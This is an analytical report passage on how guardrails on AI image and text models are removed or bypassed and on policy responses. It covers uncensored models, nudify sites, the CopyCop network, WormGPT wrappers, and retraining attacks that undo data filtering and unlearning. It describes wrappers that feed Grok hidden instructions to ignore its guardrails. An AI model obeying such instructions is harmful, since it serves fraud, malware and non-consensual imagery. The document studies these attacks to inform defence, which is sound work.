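People call a text model "uncensored" if it does not refuse harmful requests. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 of these on Hugging Face by tracing which models and data sets each one was built from. Twenty-five had more than a million downloads each. But the most popular, with 19 million, was a standard base model from the French company Mistral AI. It never had safeguards, and developers commonly build other models from it. The total therefore includes both models whose safeguards someone removed and models that never had any.

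*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) focuses more closely on deliberate removal, counting 12,360 collections of files on Hugging Face associated with removing guardrails. Of these, 3,471 contain original uncensored models and 8,164 contain compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on cheaper computers. The rest are mostly blends of several models. There are more than two compressed copies for every original, so most of what looks like a large retraining effort is redistribution. This roughly matches the third premise's prediction that a fairly small amount of skilled work spreads because other people repackage it.

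People can also use these models without downloading them. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 188 AI web applications and found that 52 used an uncensored one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports another 1,643 software projects on GitHub that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Many of the web applications offered erotic role-play or storytelling, which some consumer services refuse but which is often legal for adults. Others offered help with hacking or malicious code. The number of applications does not show how much of their use is harmful.

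### Ready-made nudify tools

The claim about casual users depends mostly on tools like these, because people who want an image rarely want to run a model themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 nudify sites with about 40 million monthly visitors. In 2023, the research firm Graphika had found 34 providers with just over 24 million visitors in a single month. Taken at face value, these figures show that the number of providers grew fivefold in under three years and their audience by two-thirds.

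The two samples differ too much for that comparison. Graphika counted providers of synthetic NCII. The Institute counted websites, and it included face-swap tools, clothes changers and general image editors that people can misuse. One business may also run several sites. When the Institute closely examined 28 of its busier sites, it found at least a dozen groups of sites that appeared to share an operator. The Institute's longer list also includes less-visited sites. Its sites averaged about 220,000 visitors each, even though one had nine million, while Graphika's providers averaged about 700,000. The visitor numbers are estimates from a web analytics company.

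The website figures also leave out part of the market. The Institute found at least 36 bots on the messaging service Telegram that make such images. The market has probably grown since 2023, as the Institute believes, but the growth can't be measured from these figures. They are still enough to establish that a large market exists for people with no technical skill.

Visitors face few barriers to using these sites. Of the 163 sites the Institute could reach from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, only two verified that visitors were adults. Free samples and low prices mean that even a casual user needs little money or effort.

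Running such a tool is also becoming easier. Wang and colleagues found two companies that run 3,930 of the adapted image models on their own computers and offer them through an API, so an app operator does not need to download a model or buy hardware. The companies do not publish usage figures, so the researchers could not tell how many of the models people were using, or for what. The Institute did not generate images to find out which models the nudify sites run, so the sites' dependence on open-weight models is a well-supported inference that researchers have not confirmed site by site.

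### CopyCop

Propaganda tests the first half of the conclusion, about determined actors. CopyCop is a Russian influence network that publishes fake local news sites and fabricated stories about Western politicians. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) traces more than 300 websites created in 2025 to the network. The security company judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the sites with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Most of the content is real news articles that an AI model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant.

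Recorded Future considers it very likely, for several reasons, that the network now runs uncensored models on its own servers instead of paying for a commercial service. Dougan told a Moscow audience in January 2025 about using an uncensored version of Meta's Llama, and later claimed in a French television interview that he did not rely on commercial services. The interview also showed code for running a model locally. Analysts also found a login page for self-hosted models on a website connected to Dougan. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU paid for the servers.

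The company is less sure which models the network uses. It names two likely candidates, both modified versions of a small Llama model. It bases this guess on the popularity of those versions and on a stray passage in one article stating the AI's knowledge cutoff, a date that models often get wrong.

This is close to an ideal example for the critics. A well-funded group wanted something that Western companies did not want to supply, so it ran a free model where no company could suspend its account. But refusals may not have been the main reason. Dougan complained that existing models had a Western bias and asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles on which to retrain them. Changing a model's point of view in this way would appeal to the network even if ChatGPT refused nothing.

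Leaving the best commercial models also made CopyCop's output less reliable. It published some articles with the model's own remarks still in them, such as a note about the aims of the rewrite, and its operators struggled to get output in a consistent format. Such slips make the network easier to expose. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can damage its ability to follow instructions. But the suspected models are also small, with about eight billion parameters, and small models make such mistakes even without retraining, so the errors do not show how much retraining contributed.

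Other governments' operatives have kept using mainstream products. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* mentions an OpenAI report on the misuse of ChatGPT by states including Russia, China, Iran and North Korea to write malware, mass-produce disinformation and study potential targets. A determined actor can leave a guarded service, but may not bother if enough of its requests get past the guardrails.

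### WormGPT and its imitators

WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals built on an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, appeared in June 2023. Its creator shut it down that August, after a journalist revealed who was behind it. Other sellers then took over the name.

The security firm Cato Networks examined two of the later products, and The Record described its findings. One was a wrapper, a product that passes its customers' requests to somebody else's model. It sent them to Grok with hidden instructions to ignore its guardrails. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, in much the same way. Neither seller had built a new model. Products of this sort typically cost €60 to €100 a month.

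Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that most criminal AI products are wrappers, retrained open-weight models or combinations of existing tools, and that some are scams. Later versions of WormGPT share no code with the original. Google found that another service, advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their guardrails bypassed. Many criminals spend even less by using free tools or stolen accounts on legitimate services. The trade in stolen accounts suggests that guardrails have not driven criminals away from mainstream AI.

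These products suggest that providers may be able to avoid a guardrail without retraining a model. If a few paragraphs of hidden instructions are enough, the critics can make their case with a weaker second premise. Their conclusion that guardrails are easy to avoid still holds, and it even looks stronger for this kind of misuse. But a wrapper around Grok works because Grok's own guardrails are weak, not because anyone retrained the model, and xAI could strengthen those guardrails.

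xAI can also cut off a seller whose hidden instructions it spots among the requests it receives, although a Cato researcher told The Record that this could become a game of cat and mouse. Mistral AI has no such power over a copy of Mixtral on a seller's own computer. Two products with the same brand name and similar prices can therefore differ completely in whether anyone is able to shut them down, and a customer may never know which kind they have bought.

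Subscribers to a Grok wrapper are paying for a model that the public can also use directly, so the product's value lies mostly in getting past the refusals. Some customers evidently find the refusals enough of a nuisance to pay to avoid them. Others may believe the advertising and think they are getting a model built specially for crime. Both groups are more like the customers of nudify sites than like CopyCop, because they want someone else to have dealt with the guardrails for them.

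The argument depends mainly on why sellers use wrappers. If they have no way to get retrained models, better guardrails on mainstream services could put many of them out of business. If they just prefer mainstream models because those are better and easier to use, they could switch to retrained ones when a wrapper stopped working. Sellers are unlikely to lack the means, because they could use one of the many free uncensored models instead of retraining one themselves.

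Quality is the more plausible reason. *Malla* (2024), an early study of criminal AI services, identified four models without effective filtering behind the products it examined. Two were open-weight, and two were older OpenAI models, which customers could use only through the company. The OpenAI models were better at producing malicious code and phishing messages and websites, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. OpenAI retired both models in January 2024, and the researchers could not find a downloadable copy of either, so anyone who had built a service on them had to find another model.

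How much attackers lose by switching to a retrained model depends on the task. A modest open-weight model can write a fluent, believable phishing email, so a seller who lost access to a commercial model would probably lose few customers. Model quality matters more to someone who needs help with a difficult attack on a well-defended network. For that person, a stronger model that sometimes refuses is more useful than a retrained one that never refuses but is often wrong.

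## The view that safeguards belong in the model and where it is shared

Refusals and filters on a consumer service apply only after a developer has built a model and decided how to release it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that those earlier decisions shape misuse more than anything added later. In their account, a few developers make most of the models that people adapt to produce NCII, and a few model-sharing platforms distribute most of the adaptations. Developers can keep sexual material out of the training data and test how a model behaves after someone retrains it for abuse, and platforms can remove models made for abuse. These measures won't stop a determined actor, but they make abuse harder for everyone who later adapts or uses the models.

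The researchers measured how concentrated the supply is by searching for ten popular families of open-weight video models by name on six Reddit forums, a large platform for image and video models, and an archive of that platform's content. Alibaba's Wan accounted for 40 per cent of the results on the sexual forums, 62 per cent of the sexual models on the platform and archive, and 94 per cent of the sexual videos on the platform.

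Wan also had 91 per cent of the platform's other videos, so its lead in sexual videos mostly reflects general popularity. That hardly weakens the argument, because its developer's choices affect most of the sexual videos whatever made Wan popular. A bigger limitation is that the searches covered all sexual content, including fictional and consensual material. Searching for NCII itself raises ethical and legal problems, so the researchers assumed that NCII follows the same pattern.

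### Three image generators

Comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion 1 could not separate the effect of open weights from the effect of training data. Stable Diffusion 2, Stability AI's next model, allows a better, though still rough, test because it was as easy to download as version 1 but was trained on images filtered to remove adult content.

| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
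|---|---|---|---|
| First release | April 2022 | August 2022 | November 2022 |
| Weights | Kept by OpenAI | Published | Published |
| Sexual material in training data | Filtered out | Weakly filtered | Filtered out |
| Safety filter | Run by OpenAI | Users could switch it off | Users could switch off any filter |
| Search results for sexual images on one large platform | Not counted | At least 179,345 | 128 |
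| Sexual adapted models on that platform | Not counted | 37,075 | 186 |

Kamachee and colleagues found about 1,400 times as many results for sexual images with version 1 as with version 2. The true gap is probably larger, because the platform stopped counting results for one of the three searches at 100,000. They also quote Reddit users who said people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images.

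But people may have disliked version 2 for other reasons. One of the quoted users complained that it was also bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. If few people used it for anything, it would have produced few sexual images even without the data filtering.

The counts of adapted models allow a rough correction for popularity. For every 100 non-sexual adaptations, version 1 had 49 sexual ones and version 2 had 20. Those ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual adaptations of version 1 and 930 of version 2, an 81-fold gap. Version 1's greater popularity therefore explains most of the 199-fold gap in sexual models, leaving a difference of about two and a half times. Kamachee and colleagues give no count of non-sexual images, but if those also differed 81-fold, the same correction would shrink the gap in sexual images from 1,400-fold to about 17-fold.

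This correction may remove too much, because the filtering could have made version 2 unpopular by driving away people who wanted sexual images and the volunteers who built tools for them. The data are consistent with a large effect from filtering, but the 1,400 figure does not measure the size of that effect.

The counts also don't show that version 2 reduced the total number of sexual images, since anyone who wanted to make them could keep using version 1. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" objection. They reply that obstacles can reduce misuse even when people can get around them, and cite piracy research in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. They expect obstacles to matter especially for NCII because many of its makers are minors. The piracy figure suggests a modest but worthwhile effect, though NCII, unlike a pirated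 film, has no legal substitute.

The objection weakens when the technology changes. Hawkins and colleagues saw uploads of adapted models jump when the more capable Flux appeared, which suggests that people move on from old models. An image generator from 2022 is also poor at making realistic video, so the developers of the first good video models had a fresh chance to limit abuse. The results so far are discouraging. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, records 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The charity does not say which models made them. One capable but poorly protected model family can supply a great deal of abuse, so the argument works best if all the leading developers act.

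### Filtering the training data

A refusal covers knowledge that the model still has, whereas filtering the training data is meant to leave nothing for retraining to expose.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data on language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one from scratch on unfiltered text, and the others from scratch on text with documents removed if they covered biology that could be misused to make a weapon. A keyword search cleared more than nine-tenths of the documents for use without further checks. The strictest filter discarded all the rest, while a gentler version had a small language model check some of them first. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

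The team then tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the harder of two tests, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The team next attacked the filtered models by retraining them on the kind of text that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps, each a small round of adjustments to the weights. Filtering held up far better than defences added after training, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

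Retraining a model for ten thousand steps still takes little money or equipment. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and Casper and colleagues estimate that such retraining may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text would be harder to obtain. The collection they used was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, yet its makers spent more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. Assembling dangerous documents might take more money and expertise.

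Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A second defence, added after training, reduced this problem, but no model withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

Scarce data may make filtering harder to undo in biology, but anyone who wants to teach an image model about naked bodies can easily find pictures and needs no scientific training to choose them. People taught Stable Diffusion 2 some of what it lacked, as the 186 sexual adaptations show. The same kind of filtering would probably be much easier to undo for nudify tools, so the biology results should not be used to predict how well it would work against them.

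Wan is an example of how little a general promise to filter training data may mean. Alibaba published almost no details of how it had filtered the data and did not answer Kamachee and colleagues' questions. The filter may have missed a lot, or users may have since trained the model on the kind of material it lacked. Outsiders cannot tell which, so Wan's popularity for sexual videos is evidence against that filter but not against filtering in general.

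Filtering has drawbacks besides the computing power it requires. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed more than 8 per cent of the documents, including useful science, because the team preferred to discard too much rather than too little. An image model trained without nudity is also less useful to artists and to adults making consensual erotica. Kamachee and colleagues accept that such uses can be legitimate, but they argue for filtering because the ability to generate nudity also harms people who never consented.

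Adapted models sometimes keep the protection they inherit. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face against three kinds of attack. Many retained some safety even without added safeguards, but others were highly unsafe, including some whose descriptions seemed harmless. They also found that automatic detectors exaggerated the danger, because some flagged images did not match the request or were too distorted to be convincing. The results support the idea that developers' choices can carry through to later versions, though other features of the models could also explain why some were safer than others.

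### Unlearning and resistance to retraining

Developers can try to remove an ability from a trained model, a process researchers call unlearning. This costs far less than training a new model on filtered data. One method trains small additions to the model so that harmful material no longer produces its usual pattern of internal activity, while ordinary material still does. The model then behaves as if it had lost the ability.

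O'Brien and colleagues compared unlearning with filtering. Before any tampering, they performed about equally well. But retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the unlearning, while the filtered models were unchanged. Unlearning had apparently hidden the knowledge without erasing it. The two defences still worked better together against several attacks, partly because unlearning made it harder for the model to use a dangerous passage that someone gave it.

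Most unlearning methods for image models are similarly fragile. Kamachee and colleagues describe a more promising one that resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images while leaving the model able to learn from harmless ones. Keeping that ability matters because blocking all further training would remove much of the reason for publishing the weights.

A defence that lasted 10,000 steps and one that lasted 2,500 can't be compared directly, because the two experiments used different kinds of model, different data and different definitions of failure. *TamperBench* (2026) found that earlier researchers had chosen their own attacks and measures, and it proposes a common set of tests for language models. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Common tests make results comparable, but they can't rule out a stronger attack that nobody has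 tried.

Developers continue to release capable models without durable protection. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in Anthropic's September tests, the open-weight language model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, removing its safety restrictions made it comply with every harmful request. Research papers describe better defences, but these help only if the developers of leading models use them.

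### What developers disclose

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences for the ten video model families to find out what their developers had done about sexual misuse.

| Measure | Developers that mentioned it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4, each in less than a paragraph |
| Safety training, unlearning or protection against tampering | 1 |
| Testing for sexual content | 1, in less than a paragraph |
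| Testing after harmful fine-tuning | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Mention of NCII in the licence | 5 |

More developers mentioned a licence term, which they can hardly enforce, than any technical measure. The lack of testing after harmful fine-tuning is more serious, because much of the abuse comes from versions that other people have retrained. A developer that tests only the original model learns how it responds on release day. Testing it after harmful fine-tuning would also show how much work that retraining takes.

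A developer may have used safeguards that its technical report does not mention. The researchers read only English-language documents, and several of the developers are based outside English-speaking countries. The researchers wrote to all ten developers, but only the developers of CogVideoX replied. Their short reply said that they had filtered some data and run some tests, but not how much. Without details, researchers cannot check which safeguards worked or easily tell careful developers from careless ones.

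Developers of text models report little more. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer published the results of hostile fine-tuning before release. That example shows that a large developer can do such tests and still publish the weights.

Staged release would give developers another chance to find problems. A company could first offer the model only on its own servers, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights after fixing any problems found. Publishing the weights would still be irreversible, and the process may be too expensive for a university or small company. The Internet Watch Foundation also wants independent testing before release, and has welcomed a British government measure that would let designated bodies such as itself test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material.

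### What platforms leave available

A model-sharing platform can act after release, when the developer no longer controls the weights, and one decision can affect many files. In 2025, the large image-model platform that Hawkins and colleagues had studied banned models of real, identifiable people. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the ban would remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in that study. Users re-uploaded thousands of banned models to Hugging Face, so the ban's effect depended partly on another platform's rules.

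Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent, but the company has enforced them inconsistently. In July 2025 journalists sent it the addresses of models designed to make sexual images of celebrities, some of them teenagers. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models but not all. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described other tools on the platform for making fake nudes of named American politicians and a judge. These were clear violations because the creators had stated what the tools were for.

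Less obvious cases are harder to find. Kamachee and colleagues searched two platforms for words often used as code for abusive models and found more than 26,000 results. They caution that such a word in a model's name does not prove what the model is for. Deleting every match would also remove harmless models, but waiting for complaints would leave many harmful ones online.

### The audit of Hugging Face

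Hugging Face also runs models through "Spaces", small web apps, usually made by users, that let visitors try a model in a browser without downloading it. By July 2026 the platform had 1.5 million Spaces. When one of these apps undresses someone in a photograph, Hugging Face is hosting the tool as well as distributing files.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these apps in three ways. They first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent showed signs of checking their output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. A letter from Senator Margaret Wood Hassan to the company's chief executive (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) puts the number of apps reviewed at nearly 500, so about 15 showed such signs.

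The code review may have missed protections inside the models, and it covered many apps that nobody would use to undress a person. The researchers therefore identified the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and gave each the same plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse this kind of request. One picture and one request cannot establish how often a model complies, and nine top-ranked models do not represent the whole platform. However, a visitor looking for an image editor is likely to find these models first, and a casual user would have needed no special wording to get the same result from the seven that complied.

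For the third test, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message, and recorded what people asked for. In one week the apps received 1,081 different submissions, of which 73 per cent were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83 per cent (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture. Women were the targets in 95 per cent of these cases. The researchers judged that 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, roughly 50, targeted a minor. Recognisable people featured in only 3.6 per cent of submissions.

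Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent figure a lower bound because they did not advertise their apps as sexual. But it could be too high for image editors in general. Someone whose request ends in an error may reword it and try again, and removing exact duplicates would not catch those attempts. The researchers recorded no account details, so they could not tell many users from a few persistent ones. An unknown app may also attract people whom better-known services have refused, while people with ordinary photographs to edit have little reason to look for one. A language model sorted the requests, with manual checks on a sample. The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The experiment is good evidence of demand for undressing tools on Hugging Face, but not of how common that demand is across the platform.

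AI Forensics told Hugging Face about the findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback. According to Hassan's letter, which cites WIRED, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said it would not be technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried, how many apps could make NCII and how many it had removed. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children had referred the findings to the European Commission and two national authorities.

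A simpler approach remains possible despite the company's technical objection. In August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make NCII. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found apps that could. A platform could use such a system to test each app without inspecting every visitor's request, then require a safety filter on apps that fail or take them down. The prototype shows this is feasible, but the update gives no error rate, and developers can change an app after it passes.

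Testing is less decisive for text models, because a novelist, a security researcher and a criminal can all use a model that refuses nothing. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July whose tags indicated that someone had removed their guardrails. The platform's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code, but they do not clearly prohibit a model that answers everything. In October the company removed a model that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks. Other models advertised for the same purpose stayed online, and the company did not explain why.

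## The view that business models and deployment incentives must be regulated

Filtering training data and testing hosted apps both depend on companies that want to limit abuse, or at least fear the consequences of allowing it. A nudify provider's interest runs the other way. Advocates of market regulation build their case on that difference:

1. Specialist providers sell abusive output because people pay for it.
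2. A legal duty to build in safeguards means little to a firm whose product is the absence of safeguards.
3. Such firms depend on a few intermediaries, which have other business to protect and can cut them off.
4. Rules should therefore target revenue, distribution and decisions to release AI features, alongside the design of models.

Rules against specialist providers are meant to lower displacement, *d* in the formula *b* × (1 − *d*), by leaving blocked users with fewer and more expensive alternatives. Rules on release decisions would raise the block rate, *b*, by making weak guardrails cost mainstream companies more than strong ones.

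### How a nudify business makes money

Sites that sell images for cents can afford to give a few away, and the free images show visitors what they would be buying. The sites then offer credits for more images, or a subscription. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found bundles of credits for $9.99 to $49.99 and subscriptions that mostly cost $9.99 to $19.99 a month. Customers who buy in bulk can pay as little as 10 to 50 cents per image. Many sites can now also turn a single photograph into a short explicit video, and Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that their number is growing.

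Affiliates do much of the selling. An affiliate gets a personal link, posts it where potential customers might see it, and receives a share of what they spend. One site advertises commissions of up to 40 per cent, or about $4 on a $9.99 subscription, and pays them weekly in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. At least 12 of the Institute's 181 sites had a page for affiliates, and several more mentioned a programme elsewhere. Telegram bots have a simpler version that lets users earn money by inviting others.

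The ten busiest sites received about 26 million visits in three months from links on other websites, 5.8 million from social media and 4.4 million from display advertisements. YouTube alone sent 1.8 million and X 1.3 million, far more than the 248,000 from Telegram. The Institute found YouTube videos that promoted particular tools and explained how to get discount codes. It also collected 5,745 links to commercial nudify sites on X, and two sites accounted for 82 per cent of them. One site ran at least five coordinated accounts. The Institute could not tell how many of these links paid a commission, but the commission system explains why banning one promoter achieves little. The provider has not paid that promoter a salary, and other affiliates continue to promote the site.

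### What the sites earn

Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify sites by hand for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a joint investigation with the publication Indicator, and produced what the investigators believe is the first estimate of the industry's turnover. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* puts this at about $36 million a year, excluding sales on Telegram, or an average of roughly $420,000 a site. The largest sites probably make many times more than that and most of the others much less, since one site attracted more than a fifth of all the visitors in the Institute's later survey.

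The estimate is of turnover, before commissions, computing and payment fees. It comes from outsiders because these businesses do not publish accounts. A claim from inside the trade suggests that the order of magnitude is plausible. The site with the 40 per cent commission says it has paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, which would mean they had brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. However, the site makes this claim to recruit more affiliates and does not give the period it covers.

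Demand for nudify sites has held up. Ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). These figures support the first premise for nudify sites, but they do not cover the people on 4chan who make nonconsensual nude images for praise.

### Why a design duty changes little

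A company has a financial reason to add a safeguard when

*p* × *f* > *c* + *s*

Here *f* is the penalty for going without the safeguard, *p* is how much the safeguard lowers the chance of that penalty, *c* is its running cost, and *s* is the profit lost on sales it prevents. *s* is small for a photo editor whose customers mostly want to fix holiday pictures, but a working filter would end almost all of a nudify site's business.

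Suppose a site makes $400,000 a year and its operator sees a 5 per cent chance of punishment in any year. The operator would have to expect a fine of more than $8 million if punished before the filter made financial sense, and at that point closing the site would make just as much sense. Most advocates would be content with that outcome. But raising the chance of punishment means identifying the operator, and 144 of the 181 domains in the Institute's survey hid their owner's name from the public register. The Institute identified 14 companies behind the sites, and none was registered in a country with transparent ownership rules.

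Britain's age-check rules show how these firms respond to an existing design duty. Since July 2025, sites that carry pornography have had to verify that visitors in the United Kingdom are adults. Besides the two nudify sites that do so, the Institute found 61 that only asked visitors to click a button saying they were 18 or over, and 100 that did nothing. A button loses hardly any customers, which fits the prediction that such firms will adopt only safeguards that cost them nothing. However, the sample included general image editors that may not count as pornography sites. A duty with quicker penalties might also work better.

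Some nudify providers also could not add a meaningful safeguard without changing what they sell, because a filter that blocked abusive requests would block the service itself. An article published by the computing association USENIX describes these sites as commercial products made specifically to nudify people, some of which claim to have sold such images since 2018.

### Which firms the sites depend on

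The same comparison of costs gives a different result for an intermediary. A large hosting or payment company that drops a nudify site loses one small customer, so *s* is close to zero. Its main cost is *c*, the work of finding such customers, which a modest penalty or some bad publicity could outweigh.

Two surveys counted how many sites use particular services.

| Service | Sites using it | Survey |
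|---|---|---|
| Amazon or Cloudflare, to host or deliver pages | 62 of 85 | Lakatos |
| Google sign-in | 53 of 85 | Lakatos |
| Cloudflare, to deliver pages and absorb attacks | 104 of 181 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Google Tag Manager, to run tracking and marketing code | 93 of 181 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Namecheap, to register a web address | 65 of 181 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
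| Vercel, to host pages | 28 of 181 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |

The two surveys had different samples and inferred most of this from source code and technical records, but both found that a few well-known companies serve most of the market. Lakatos and Indicator identified these companies' customers with a small team, so this evidently does not take a large investigation.

A site can use a service without depending on it, though. A site that lost Google sign-in could ask customers for an email address and password instead, which would put off a few of them and perhaps make the site look less respectable. Losing Cloudflare would expose it to attacks until it moved to a competitor. The Institute points out that the sites' modern software lets them switch quickly, so it recommends that service providers act together instead of one at a time.

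A web address may be harder to give up, because more than half the visits to the busiest sites come from people who go there directly. Operators appear to have prepared for losing an address also. Many run several sites, and they can use a Telegram channel to tell customers where to go next.

Some intermediaries also earn money from these businesses. By the end of 2025, Indicator had found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms that year, including at least 9,156 since 10 September. Meta had publicly promised in June to act against such advertising. X was charging one popular nudify provider for a verification badge. Hosting and payment companies can plausibly say they did not know what they were supporting, but that defence is much weaker for an advertising platform with a rule against the product. The sums are trivial for Meta, so the more likely explanation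 is that it spends too little on checking advertisements. Advocates of regulation conclude that intermediaries need a legal duty to check, because a voluntary policy gives them little reason to do so thoroughly.

### Where the money goes

Payments are in theory the most promising point of pressure, because a business can replace a host in an afternoon but has no reason to operate without revenue. Nudify providers have accordingly put a lot of effort into protecting their ability to take payments.

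The Institute detected the names or code of familiar payment companies on many sites, including Square on 39 and PayPal on 20, but the card payments it traced ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries. With these payments, the site receives cryptocurrency, and the customer's bank may not be able to tell what the purchase was for. Other sites take cryptocurrency directly. At least four of the 28 sites in the closer study also accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend inside Telegram. Many nudify bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments.

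These arrangements mostly change which companies can stop a sale. Lakatos names Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram as companies that some sites use, directly or through another firm, to take card payments. Each could refuse a seller it had identified. Apple and Google have less information, since they see someone buying Stars but not what that person later does with them. Telegram is better placed to know, because the Stars are transferred on its own service. The only sales no company can stop are those where the customer already owns cryptocurrency and sends it from a private wallet.

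Few casual users are likely to do that for a $10 purchase. One site with more than a million monthly visitors accepts 12 cryptocurrencies, but it also recruits people to collect customers' money through their personal payment accounts, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. It would probably not take on that expense if cryptocurrency worked just as well for its customers. A rule that made card payments and in-app currencies unavailable could therefore cost these businesses a good share of their sales, even if customers could still pay in cryptocurrency. Nobody has yet measured how large a share.

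### The precedent from spam

Advocates of cutting off payments often cite research on spam. By 2011 spam filters had been improving for years, yet the spam business continued. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) asked which part of that business would be hardest to replace. They collected three months of spam, followed the links to the sellers' sites, and recorded who registered and hosted each one. They then made more than 100 purchases to find out which banks received the money.

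The sellers dealt in medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They had many places to register and host a site, but 95 per cent of the products depended on merchant accounts at "just a handful of banks", according to the researchers. One bank in Azerbaijan handled over 60 per cent of the test purchases, according to ICIR, a research centre involved in the work. The researchers proposed that card networks refuse payments to banks known to serve spammers, Discover's *How to stop spammers* reports. The United States already restricted some online gambling payments in a similar way.

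Spam sellers closely resembled nudify sites in some respects. They also relied on affiliates, who kept 30 to 50 per cent of the money they brought in, according to *L23 click trajectories*, a set of lecture notes on the study. In both trades, many easily replaced people do the advertising, but only a few firms handle the money.

The 95 per cent figure measures concentration, not the effect of closing the accounts. When companies that owned the imitated brands later tried to close them, some sellers adapted. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016), by one of the spam researchers, describes "rogue payment facilitators" that had begun to sell card processing to counterfeiters whose own accounts were at risk. McCoy considered these services essential to the sellers' continued profits, which suggests that the pressure hurt. McCoy and other researchers also used undercover shoppers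 to trace the payments, and the sellers soon responded. "Anything you try - they adapt to", McCoy said in Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*.

Nudify sites differ from spam sellers in ways that mostly make them harder to stop. They can take cryptocurrency and in-app currencies, which were of little use to spammers in 2011. They have nothing to manufacture or ship, so they can survive on less revenue. Their free samples do harm before anyone pays. A drug or software company could pay investigators to buy from counterfeiters month after month and report each account, but a teenager targeted by a classmate cannot afford that and may not even know which site the classmate used. Payment companies will probably get a steady flow of accurate reports only if a regulator or a funded charity supplies them.

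Payment problems may, however, deter visitors to nudify sites more than they would have deterred spam customers. Some people buying cheap medicine or a watch through spam would have put up with an awkward payment, but many visitors to a nudify site are acting on impulse and may leave after a checkout fails twice. As with the argument that chatbot guardrails deter casual users, the effect depends on how many people give up.

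### The incentives of mainstream companies

The comparison of *p* × *f* with *c* + *s* also applies to companies such as xAI and OpenAI, whose income does not depend on abuse. Permissive features bring in users and subscriptions, while safeguards use staff and computing power and block some legitimate requests. Ding and colleagues note that AI companies have begun adding "spicy" and "erotica" modes to chatbots, and that advocates expect these to lead to more NCII. Much of the material companies sell through these modes is lawful adult content, which makes *s* large for the company and hard for a regulator to dismiss.

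xAI and Anthropic stand near opposite ends of the range. One of xAI's first responses to the outcry over Grok was to limit image generation through the public account to subscribers. Anyone who could still get a sexual image from that account was then a paying customer, which is the substance of Virginia's complaint. A nudify site's customers go through the same steps, from free images to a paywall.

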